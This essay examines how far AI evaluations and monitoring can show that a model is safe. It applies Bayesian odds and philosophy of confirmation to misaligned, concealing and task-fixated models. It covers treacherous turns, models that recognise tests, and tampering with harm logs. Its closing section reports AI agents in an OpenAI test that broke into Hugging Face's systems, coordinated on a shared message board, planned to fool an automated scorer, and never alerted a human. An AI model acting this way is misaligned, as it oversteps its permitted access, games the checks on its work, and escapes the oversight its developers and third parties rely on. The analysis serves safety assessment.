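# Whether Evaluations and Monitoring Can Establish That an AI Model Is Safe

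## What a safety claim says and how evidence bears on it

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents, test each new model before release and watch it once people use it. They cite the results when they tell regulators, customers and the public that the model is safe. Most of this evidence comes from evaluations, which are tests of a model's behaviour or abilities under conditions the tester sets up, and from monitoring, which means watching a model's actions, reasoning or internal states while it does real work. How much either one establishes depends on what "safe" means in the claim and on how probable the same results would be if the model were dangerous.

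### What evaluators and monitors observe

An evaluator gives the model a task and scores the output. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. Others measure what it tends to do when it has a choice. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes honeypots, which are staged situations in which a model could cause harm, apparently undetected, so that evaluators can see whether it takes the opportunity. Both kinds of evaluation show how the model acted on a finite set of staged tasks, and any conclusion beyond those tasks is an inference.

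The inference can go wrong even when the test is good. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026), a biochemist's essay on reading evaluations as laboratory experiments, compares two ways of testing geography. One examiner asks for the capital of Laos, and another offers a choice of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Each learns something different about the person's knowledge. Similarly, a model that spots errors that testers planted in published laboratory protocols may not be able to help someone whose own experiment has failed.

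A monitor (a person, a program or another AI model) reads records of a model's real work, such as the commands it ran, the text it wrote before it answered or acted (its chain of thought), and sometimes the numerical activity inside its network. An evaluator chooses the situations a model faces and can deliberately stage a rare and dangerous one, whereas a monitor has to wait for such a situation to arise but then sees how the model behaves in a real one. Both evaluation and monitoring can take place before or after release, since developers also evaluate released models and monitor models that only their own staff use.

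Developers also use evidence besides evaluations and monitoring. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, has sections on experience with earlier models, monitoring during training, and relevant abilities such as keeping secrets.

### Misaligned, benign and safe

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, where the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. This definition is broad enough to include a chatbot that flatters its users. A narrower one is more useful for judging the risk of serious harm. In this narrower sense, a misaligned model is disposed to pursue ends its developers did not intend, in ways that could cause serious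 harm. A benign model lacks that disposition, though it may still write faulty code, invent a reference or delete the wrong file.

A disposition can exist before it shows. A glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and a model can be misaligned for months before a situation arises that reveals it. Evaluators cannot observe the disposition directly, so they infer it from the model's behaviour.

"Benign" also differs from "safe", and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticizes AI developers for treating the two as the same. The paper takes its definition from system safety engineering, where safety means the absence of harm to others, including harm that results when a system does exactly what its makers wanted. On this view, a benign model can be unsafe because its developers overlooked a hazard or because a criminal is using it. Conversely,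 a misaligned model may hurt nobody if it runs on a sealed computer and has no way to act on anything. Evidence about a model's disposition therefore settles only part of a safety claim, though that part is the hardest to test.

### Three claims that go by the same name

A developer who calls a model safe may be making an absolute claim, a bounded claim or a comparative claim.

The absolute claim is that harm is impossible, and no number of passed tests can prove that. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a passed test suite as evidence of good behaviour within the domain tested, and notes that the model may still behave differently outside it.

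The bounded claim is that the probability of a stated harm, in a stated use, is below a stated figure. For example, a developer might claim that a model which answers a hospital's billing queries has less than a one in ten thousand chance of causing a serious injury this year. People in the field usually use "safe" in a sense closer to this than to the absolute claim. Bengio and colleagues define a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity.

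In practice, developers tend to state the bound in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) covers harmful actions that the model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excludes cases in which people's deliberate misuse plays the central part. The report rates the overall risk "very low but not negligible". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same words about the company's models of summer 2025. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the Opus 4.6 report externally and agreed with the rating. But it found several of the supporting subclaims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

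METR was more critical of another Anthropic document from the same month, which rated the catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development as very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that rating. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). These labels show that the estimate rose, but not whether it went from one in a million to one in a thousand or from one in a hundred to one in fifty. Without a figure, nobody can compare the rating with a threshold.

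The comparative claim is weaker still. It is that a model is less likely to be dangerous than the assessor thought before seeing the evidence, or less likely to be dangerous than some other model. Either version can be true of a model that nobody should release. If the evidence lowers the probability of disaster from 60% to 40%, the first version is true, but the model is still too dangerous to release.

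### A model in a setting

Each of the three claims must name a setting to be complete. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few safety questions make sense when asked about a model alone. Their main example is phishing emails, which trick readers into opening a harmful link. The text of such an email may look like ordinary work correspondence, such as a reminder to click a link before a deadline. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To make the model refuse every phishing request, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails.

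Narayanan and Kapoor make the argument mainly about misuse. They think it also applies, less strongly, to many accidents and other failures, and they allow exceptions such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some protective measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Cullen's correction has some force for misalignment, because a disposition acquired in training, unlike a criminal's intentions, goes with the model into every product that uses it. But the harm it can do still depends on the setting. The same misaligned model is a small problem if it answers trivia questions and a large one if it can change a company's code with nobody checking.

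A model's abilities also vary with the setting. Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, originally scored 5% on a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, it scored 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. The 5% score therefore described only one way of running the model.

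This is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says evaluation reports should record the version of the system, the environment, the task, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk. If a test in a plain chat window finds no harmful behaviour, evaluators still need to argue why that result should apply to an agent with access to email and a bank account.

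Comparative claims also need a setting. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that assessors estimate marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. In earlier work with a larger group, they judged the marginal risk of openly downloadable models to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for fake intimate images of real people. The finding on software flaws also depends on when it was made. By 2026, Casper and colleagues reported that new models had increased the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

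### Bayes' rule in odds form

Once the claim and its setting are clear, an assessor can ask how far a given result should shift belief. Take two hypotheses, that the model is misaligned and that it is benign. The odds of misalignment are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of any piece of evidence:

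posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the assessor's odds before counting the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after counting it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the model is misaligned, divided by its probability if the model is benign. A ratio above 1 is evidence for misalignment, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however much of it there is.

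An example from Alan Turing's *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015) shows that the rule is only careful counting. (Turing wrote the paper for codebreakers during the Second World War; the date is that of the typeset edition.) Suppose that one man in five dies of heart failure, that two thirds of those men die in their beds, and that only a quarter of other men do. For a man who died in his bed, the prior odds of heart failure are 1 to 4, the likelihood ratio is two thirds divided by a quarter, or 8/3, and the posterior odds are 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. Turing admitted that his facts were probably hopeless. He also warned that such calculations assume the theories being considered are the only ones, when there may be others that nobody has suggested.

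Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and adding one bit of evidence doubles the odds, while subtracting one halves them. Turing's group preferred a smaller unit, the deciban, which is about a third of a bit and corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 5 to 4. The statistician Good, who worked with Turing on the wartime ciphers, wrote in his survey *Weight of Evidence* that a deciban is about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive.

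### A worked example

Suppose a developer puts the probability that a new model is misaligned at 10% before testing it. The developer then runs a battery of tests, which flags a model if the testers see harmful behaviour and otherwise comes out clean. The battery flags 80% of misaligned models (its catch rate) and 5% of benign ones (its false-alarm rate), so it comes out clean for 20% of misaligned models and 95% of benign ones. These figures are all invented.

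The model's result is clean. The likelihood ratio is 0.20 divided by 0.95, or 0.21. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 0.21 gives posterior odds of about 0.023, so the probability of misalignment falls from 10% to about 2.3%. In bits, the clean result adds −2.2 to the prior log odds of −3.2, giving −5.4.

Counting models gives the same answer. Among 1,000 models like this one, 100 are misaligned and 900 are benign. If all of them take the battery, 20 misaligned models and 855 benign ones pass, so 2.3% of the 875 models that pass are misaligned.

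A clean result is only weak evidence against misalignment if misaligned models pass the battery 90% of the time, perhaps because its tasks never involve what they would do wrong or because the models can tell that they are being tested. If benign models still pass 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, and a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 9.5%. That is a change of about a quarter of a deciban, well below what Good thought a person could perceive.

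| Misaligned models that pass | Result | Benign models (of 900) | Misaligned models (of 100) | Likelihood ratio | Bits | Probability of misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | clean | 855 | 20 | 0.21 | −2.2 | 2.3% |
| 20% | flagged | 45 | 80 | 16 | +4.0 | 64% |
| 90% | clean | 855 | 90 | 0.95 | −0.08 | 9.5% |
| 90% | flagged | 45 | 10 | 2 | +1.0 | 18% |

A clean result can lower the probability of misalignment only because a flag would have raised it, as the flagged rows show. With the better battery, the developer had a one in eight chance of a flag, which would have raised the probability from 10% to 64%, while a clean result lowers it to 2.3%. Weighted by their likelihood, the two outcomes average 10%, the probability the developer started with, so no developer can expect a test to lower the probability on average.

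The better battery's clean result fully supports a comparative claim, because the model is less likely to be misaligned than the developer had thought. It does not support an absolute claim, because 20 of the 100 misaligned models also passed. It provides only part of the support for a bounded claim, because 2.3%, or about one in 44, is the chance that the model is misaligned, not the chance that it will cause harm. To estimate the chance of harm, the developer also has to estimate what a misaligned model could do with the tools and under the safeguards of this setting, then add the harm that a benign model might do there through error or misuse.

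With either battery, the developer could truthfully announce that the model passed every safety test and that 95% of benign models do too. Readers could not tell whether the probability of misalignment was now 2.3% or 9.5%, because the announcement omits how often misaligned models pass.

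## Whether evidence can confirm safety at all

When a model passes its tests, its developer may say that the results confirm the model is safe. Philosophers have argued for most of a century about what "confirm" means and whether any finite amount of evidence can confirm a claim as general as "this model never causes serious harm". They disagree about what the same passing result shows, partly because they are answering different questions.

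### Raising a probability and making it high

In the 1962 preface to *Logical Foundations of Probability*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap pointed out that evidence can "confirm" a hypothesis in two senses, by raising its probability or by making its probability high. In the worked example, the developer gave the model a 90% chance of being benign before any test. A clean result raises that to 97.7% with the better battery and to 90.5% with the weaker one, so both results confirm the hypothesis in the first sense. In the second sense, someone who counts 90% as high would have called it confirmed before testing began, and someone who demands 99% would not call it confirmed after either result. The two senses can also conflict. A flag from the weaker battery lowers the chance that the model is benign, but only to 82%, which some people would still count as high.

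In *Statistical Evidence* (1997), the statistician Richard Royall distinguished three questions about the same data: how strongly it favours one hypothesis over another, what to believe now, and what to do. The likelihood ratio answers the first. The second also requires a prior, and the third requires a judgment of how bad each kind of error would be. Two assessors can therefore agree on how strong the evidence from a test is and still disagree about releasing the model.

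Royall suggested a way to interpret the first answer. Suppose an urn holds either all white balls or equal numbers of white and black. Three white draws in a row, with replacement, favour the all-white urn by 8 to 1, which Royall called fairly strong evidence. Five favour it by 32 to 1, which he called strong. The better battery's clean result is 4.75 times as probable from a benign model as from a misaligned one, which is equivalent to slightly more than two white draws. The weaker battery's clean result, at 1.06 to 1, is equivalent to about a twelfth of one draw.

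Likelihoodists such as Royall hold that evidence always favours one hypothesis over another, so the question "is there evidence that the model is safe?" is incomplete without a rival hypothesis. The figure of 4.75 compares benign models with misaligned models in general. It could be close to 1 if benign models were compared only with concealing models, which behave well whenever they expect a test.

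### Surviving a test

Karl Popper denied that evidence can make a scientific theory probable. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he argued that a universal statement covers more cases than anyone can check, so no number of favourable cases can prove it, though a single counterexample can refute it. He called a theory corroborated if it had survived serious attempts to refute it, and he insisted that corroboration describes only how the theory has performed so far. On this view, a clean evaluation result means only that nobody has yet refuted the claim that the model never causes serious harm.

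Popper's account suits the absolute claim better than the bounded one. One harmful act refutes the claim that a model will never act harmfully, but it does not strictly refute the claim that the chance of a harmful act this year is below one in ten thousand, because improbable events sometimes happen. The account also gives little help to someone who has to act, such as a regulator deciding on a release. The philosopher Wesley Salmon asked why anyone should prefer a well-corroborated theory for practical predictions if corroboration gives no information about the future.

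Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, kept Popper's emphasis on serious tests but argued that passing one can give positive grounds for a claim, provided the test would probably have found a fault if there were one. In one of her examples, a traveller weighs herself before and after a trip on several scales that all give the right weight for a book. If no scale shows a gain, the traveller has good evidence that any gain was too small for the scales to detect.

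By this standard, the better battery is a fair test and the weaker one, which flags only 10% of misaligned models, is a poor one. But the standard does not measure how probable the fault is, and critics such as the philosopher Colin Howson objected that this can mislead. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 models were misaligned, instead of 100. The better battery would pass 180 misaligned models and 95 benign ones, so about 65% of the models that passed would be misaligned, even though the test had not changed. Mayo replied to this kind of objection that the frequency of a fault in a population does not measure how well anyone has tested a particular member of it. That seems right, but someone deciding whether to release the model also needs to know how probable the fault is.

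### How close to certainty the evidence can bring us

In Bayesian terms, a hypothesis reaches probability 1 only when all its rivals fall to 0. A rival with a positive prior falls to 0 only if it implied that the observed data could not occur. Since some misaligned models would pass any realistic test, clean results never completely rule out misalignment.

Repeated test runs can bring the probability that a model is not benign as close to 0 as anyone likes, provided that the two hypotheses predict different data. The more their predictions differ, the faster the probability falls on average. If the model is benign, one run of the better battery moves the log odds towards "benign" by an average of 1.9 bits. (It comes out clean 95% of the time, which adds 2.2 bits, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, which subtracts 4.) One run of the weaker battery adds an average of 0.024 bits, so it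 would take about 80 runs to provide as much evidence, on average, as one run of the better battery.

These averages hold only if each run gives new information. If the misaligned models that pass do so because they recognise the test battery, they will pass it again, and a second clean result adds no information. In the extreme case, each possible result is as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, so the average gain is zero bits per run.

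### A harm rate of exactly zero

The absolute claim raises a further difficulty. Suppose each trial of a model has a fixed chance of harm, and the claim is that this chance is exactly zero.

An assessor with no strong opinion about how often a model causes harm might spread belief evenly over every rate from 0 to 1. This prior gives some probability to every range of rates but none to any single rate, so the claim that the rate is exactly zero starts with probability 0. Bayes' rule multiplies that starting probability, so no number of trials without harm can raise it above 0. Such trials do shift belief towards very low rates, and after 999 of them the assessor would put the chance of harm on the next trial at 1 in 1,001.

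The statistician Harold Jeffreys, working at first with the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch, proposed giving general laws a positive prior from the start. Suppose the assessor puts one half on exactly zero and spreads the other half evenly over all rates. If the rate is zero, *n* clean trials are certain. If the rate could be anything, their probability averages 1/(*n* + 1). So

probability that the rate is zero after *n* clean trials = ½ ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/(*n* + 1)) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

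After 999 clean trials this is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%.

Both assessors saw the same 999 trials and reasoned correctly, yet one gives the claim a probability of 99.9% and the other gives it zero. The difference comes entirely from their priors. The 99.9% is so high mostly because the first assessor spread the other half of the prior probability over rates such as 30% and 70%, which a few trials were enough to rule out. If that half had instead been on a rate of one in a million, 999 clean trials would have raised the probability of exactly zero from 50% to only 50.02%.

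It is also hard to justify assuming a 50% chance that a language model's rate of harm is exactly zero, because the model normally picks each piece of text at random from a range of possibilities, and many unlikely ones have a small chance of being picked. A rate of exactly zero is more plausible when the setting makes the harm impossible, as with the misaligned model on a sealed computer, but then the evidence for that rate comes from the setting.

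Carnap's system gave universal laws in an infinite world a probability of zero, but he reasonably thought this did not matter much in practice. An engineer who relies on a law of physics needs it to hold for the bridges she will build in her lifetime, not for every bridge in the universe. Likewise, a developer needs only the bounded claim that the probability of harm is low over a stated period of use.

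### Turning convergence into a bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Bayesian updating can deliver such a bound. The paper starts from a set of theories about the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. Following the majority of theories on whether an action is dangerous could go wrong if the correct theory is in the minority. Using the most pessimistic theory's estimate avoids this, since the true danger cannot exceed it. But that would rule out nearly every action, so the paper weights each theory by its posterior probability and considers only the pessimistic theories that remain plausible.

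Their first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, that the theories are distinct and countable, and that the true theory has a positive prior. Under these assumptions, the posterior converges on the true theory. For a proposed action, the bound comes from the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. After some number of observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than that theory's prediction. The result shows that this number exists but not how large it is, so nobody can know when the bound has begun to hold.

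The assumption of independent draws from one source also fits AI models poorly, because they move from testing into use and their use keeps changing. The second result does not need this assumption. It relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below *δ* times its prior. The assessor ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction *α* of the total for itself and the theories ranked above it. If *α* is less than *δ* times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true theory is always among those kept, and the highest harm estimate among them is a valid bound.

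To choose *α*, someone has to set a lower bound on the prior probability of a theory that nobody has identified. If that bound is 1% and the assessor accepts a 5% chance of failure, *α* must be below one in two thousand, which may mean that many far-fetched theories still have to be considered. In the paper's simulation, an agent played a gambling machine with ten levers that exploded if a payout was too large. With *α* near 0, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. Explosions were frequent when *α* was near 1 and the safeguard blocked few actions.

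Bengio and colleagues also describe a case in which more data does not help. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system records harm. As long as the recording works, the two make the same predictions, so new data does not change their relative odds. If the recording fails, the data favour the second theory, although the first is the one that matters. Anyone who tracks harm through a log that the model can alter faces this problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories under consideration and treating tampering with the record as a harm in its own right, so that the system avoids even a first attempt.

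The 2024 bound applies to one action at a time. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the broader question of how likely training is to produce a dangerous model. The paper proposes a predictor that answers questions with probabilities and has no goals of its own. It would learn from a fixed dataset that mostly presents statements as someone's claims ("this author wrote that…") rather than as facts. Training would not reward it for the effects of its answers, and a guardrail would withhold any answer predicted to raise the risk of a specified harm too far.

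They show that with enough computation, the predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior, and the deployed system becomes as safe as a guardrail that used the exact posterior. This result requires that such an ideal guardrail would itself keep the total risk acceptable over a whole deployment. For the posterior to approach the truth as data accumulate, they assume that at least one of the causal models under consideration is correct and that the data are informative enough to identify what matters. The posterior will not account for a hazard that the dataset does not reveal.

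The other result covers every stage of training:

probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share, before training, of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data about equally well. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. As a hypothetical example, if *R* is one in a billion and *C* is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million.

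The proof takes a few lines once *C* exists, so the strength of the bound depends on the reasons for thinking that *C* and *R* are both small. The paper argues that *R* is small because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. Its example is a mental-health chatbot that would cause such harm only if its guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent chance of one in a hundred, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. The paper calls this a heuristic, and its theorem does not assume independence. The errors might not be independent, because a single hidden disposition could produce all of them together. The paper argues that *C* is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. That condition excludes most of today's chatbots, which developers train partly by rewarding answers that people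 like.

Neither number can be computed directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues note that a search could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors among those that fit the data equally well, but could not certify the claim by finding none. Popper described the same asymmetry between refuting and confirming scientific theories. The theorem states exactly what a developer would have to establish, but much of it concerns how the model was made, and clean test results provide little evidence about that.

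### Scepticism about hidden intent

Convergence needs data that distinguish the hypotheses, and tests may not supply such data. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and pursues its real goals once people can no longer stop it. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of how the system will behave later.

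Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's argument with sceptical theism. Some atheists argue that much suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, and a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little of what God knows to infer this, since the suffering may serve a good we cannot understand. Bostrom similarly argues that we cannot infer that an AI system is benevolent from its seeming so, because it may plan further ahead than we do.

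Critics say that sceptical theism leads to moral paralysis, because someone who finds a badly injured child in the woods cannot rule out that a rescue would prevent some greater good. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn creates a similar problem, though only for beliefs about AI. If a system can hide its abilities as well as its aims, then a self-driving car or a quiz-playing computer might already be hiding both and waiting to act. He draws two opposite arguments from this. The first is that the idea is absurd and merely applies Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow to machines, so people should keep relying on careful tests. The second is that if Bostrom is right, he is not worried enough, and researchers should stop AI development altogether. Danaher concludes that the debate needs a better standard for which possibilities to take seriously.

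Prior probabilities provide such a standard. Both of Danaher's arguments treat the treacherous turn as something that might be true for all we know, but an assessor can ask how probable it is. If tests cannot distinguish a model that is concealing its aims from a benign one, they do not change the probability of concealment. If concealment was already likely, it is unreasonable to carry on as before, but an unlikely possibility does not justify paralysis.

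The appeal to absurdity has also weakened since 2015, when Danaher could cite a fairly good record of trusting AI products. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite a growing body of experiments in which models deceived people, or detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. These experiments provide evidence that a model could be concealing how it would behave later, though they do not show that any particular model is doing so.

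### Countless hypotheses that fit the record

A broader argument does not depend on the model being clever. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, the philosopher Arvan (2025) compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Every observation before that date fits both rules equally well, and the second rule has endless variants. Tests can sample only a tiny part of the situations a model might meet, and no test has ever given a model real power over humanity. Arvan concludes that researchers can never know whether a model has learned a misaligned rule until it misbehaves, and he calls the hope of reliably aligning models a fool's errand.

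The argument has the same form as a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green, not blue. Goodman asked what justifies predicting from "green" rather than "grue", and philosophers have not agreed on an answer. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) is a recent attempt based on the complexity of a model's assumptions.

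What we have observed of emeralds, aspirin and pocket calculators also fits countless rules under which they will change tomorrow, but people still trust them. If Arvan's argument showed that we can learn nothing about a model's future behaviour from testing it, it would show the same about everything else, so it proves too much. It would also undermine his own proposal to control AI models as societies control people, through police, military and social incentives, because the evidence that incentives work is also a finite record of past behaviour.

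In Bayesian terms, the argument's mistake is to infer the probability of the rival hypotheses from their number. Infinitely many rivals can share a finite total probability. Suppose an assessor assigns a probability of one half to "always truthful" and divides the rest among models that stop being truthful in the first month, the second month and so on, giving them a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and so on. After nine months of truthful behavior, infinitely many rivals remain, but their initial probabilities add up to less than a thousandth, and the probability of "always truthful" has risen to 99.8%. Arvan's own date has now passed, which rules out that version of his second rule too.

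The calculation works because each month tests one of the rival hypotheses, so it does not work for a hypothesis whose trigger never occurs during testing, such as "truthful until it has the power to win". That hypothesis fits nine months or nine years of clean results as well as honesty does, so how probable it is relative to honesty depends on the prior the assessor gives it.

### A subject with a reason to pass

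Nothing about the emeralds in Goodman's riddle would make them change colour on a chosen date. But if a misaligned model can tell that a test decides whether its developers will release, retrain or delete it, behaving well during the test and badly afterwards would serve its goals. Training may also favour this pattern, because when developers correct the misbehaviour they see, the remaining models include both benign ones and ones that misbehave only where nobody looks. "Well behaved until it is no longer under test" is therefore a much less arbitrary hypothesis than "green until January", and it deserves a higher prior.

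Volkswagen's diesel cars show that we can take this kind of hypothesis seriously without doubting induction in general. Their software recognised the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. An inspector who suspected this would have doubted only the inference from test results to emissions on the road, for a reason that did not apply to the colour of emeralds. The suspicion could also be tested, because it predicted higher emissions on ordinary roads than in the laboratory. Researchers drove the cars there with portable instruments and found far higher emissions.

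An assessor can look for an equivalent of the road test for an AI model, but a capable model may recognise that test too, and some pairs of hypotheses cannot be separated by any behavioural test, even in principle. The assessor then has to find another kind of evidence, or argue from how the model was trained that concealment was unlikely from the start. Mayo's traveller did not need to do either, because her scales could not respond differently to her than to the book, so their accuracy on the book was a good reason to trust their reading of her weight.

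## Listing the rival hypotheses and setting their starting probabilities

Researchers could test the suspicion about Volkswagen because it implied a specific prediction. The hypothesis that a model is misaligned is much vaguer. It covers models that would misbehave within an hour, models that would do so only after three days on an impossible task, and models that would never do so while observed. The better battery's 80% catch rate is an average over all of these. To know what a clean result has ruled out, an assessor has to split misalignment into kinds and decide how probable each one was before the test.

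### Six hypotheses and what each predicts

If the model is benign, any failed test should be a false alarm. Any mistakes found in monitoring should have an innocent explanation, such as a false belief about what the model was allowed to touch, and the model should stop making them once it learns the truth.

An openly misaligned model behaves the same way in tests as in real work, so harmful acts should appear in both. A concealing model behaves like a benign one wherever it expects a test or a monitor, so most tests cannot distinguish the two models.

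Some models may be misaligned only in rare or long-running situations. A short test can miss the misbehaviour even though these models don't hide it. Longer runs and stranger situations should reveal more of it, whether or not the model thinks it is being watched.

A model may also be so set on completing its task that it will break the limits people have placed on it. Such a task-fixated model counts as misaligned because it pursues a finished task or a passing score rather than the work its developers intended. It would be expected to look benign while permitted methods succeed and to start cheating when they fail, more often on harder tasks.

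Turing's warning about theories that nobody has suggested is a reason to add an "unknown other" hypothesis to the list. Nobody can specify what this hypothesis predicts, so an assessor can only give it some probability and raise that probability when something happens that was improbable under every named hypothesis.

These kinds can overlap. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asked whether models might perform well in training to gain power later, which he called scheming. He noted that a model that wants only the reward for its current task can also fake good behaviour. Each model has to go in one category for the arithmetic, so suppose a model that fits several goes in the one that makes it hardest to catch.

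The worked example had 100 misaligned models in every 1,000. The table divides those 100 by kind and keeps the better battery's totals. Its figures are also invented.

| Hypothesis | Models (of 1,000) | Flagged | Clean | Share of all clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 900 | 45 | 855 | 97.7% |
| Openly misaligned | 40 | 39 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Task-fixated | 45 | 39 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Misaligned in rare or long-running situations | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.3% |
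| Concealing | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Unknown other | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.6% |

The battery flags concealing models no more often than benign ones, and the table cautiously uses the same rate for the unknown other. (At a 5% rate, the number flagged out of five models rounds to zero.) A clean result cuts the probability of open misalignment from 4% to 0.1% but barely changes the probabilities in the last two rows. Those two kinds made up a tenth of the misaligned models before the test but half of the misaligned models that pass, so running a similar battery again would help much less than the first run did.

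### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. The test's creators think many tasks are impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass and found that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages.

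Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

The August investigation makes it hard to maintain that the agents were benign but confused, as early accounts suggested. In late July, Fortune (2026) had reported that they might not have considered the work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the investigators found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and saw none that concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a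 human, and none tried to.

The agents' motive fits task fixation better. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. An AI system classified 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, about 60% as mainly wanting information about the scorer and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions more. An agent looking for answers has a reason to break in only where answers might be, whereas one trying to fool its scorer has a reason to interfere with any check on its work.

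On either reading, the agents' behaviour depended on the task. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. If the agents had been pursuing an aim unrelated to their assignments, it is hard to see why they would have discussed mostly unsolved tasks.

The incident is also evidence against concealment in these agents. They wrote out their plans to deceive an automated scorer even though they expected it to read their transcripts. They often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about escaping human notice. However, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

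OpenAI described the incident as an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents coincided. Some evidence supports this. Agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board, and OpenAI later found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. But the same report describes agents in May leaving each other notes and trying to get around internet restrictions during ordinary training tasks. One task involved a spreadsheet and another a protein database, and in both the agent could not reach a file it needed. The scale of the July attack was exceptional, but blocked tasks are common, so I would not attribute much of the incident to rare circumstances.

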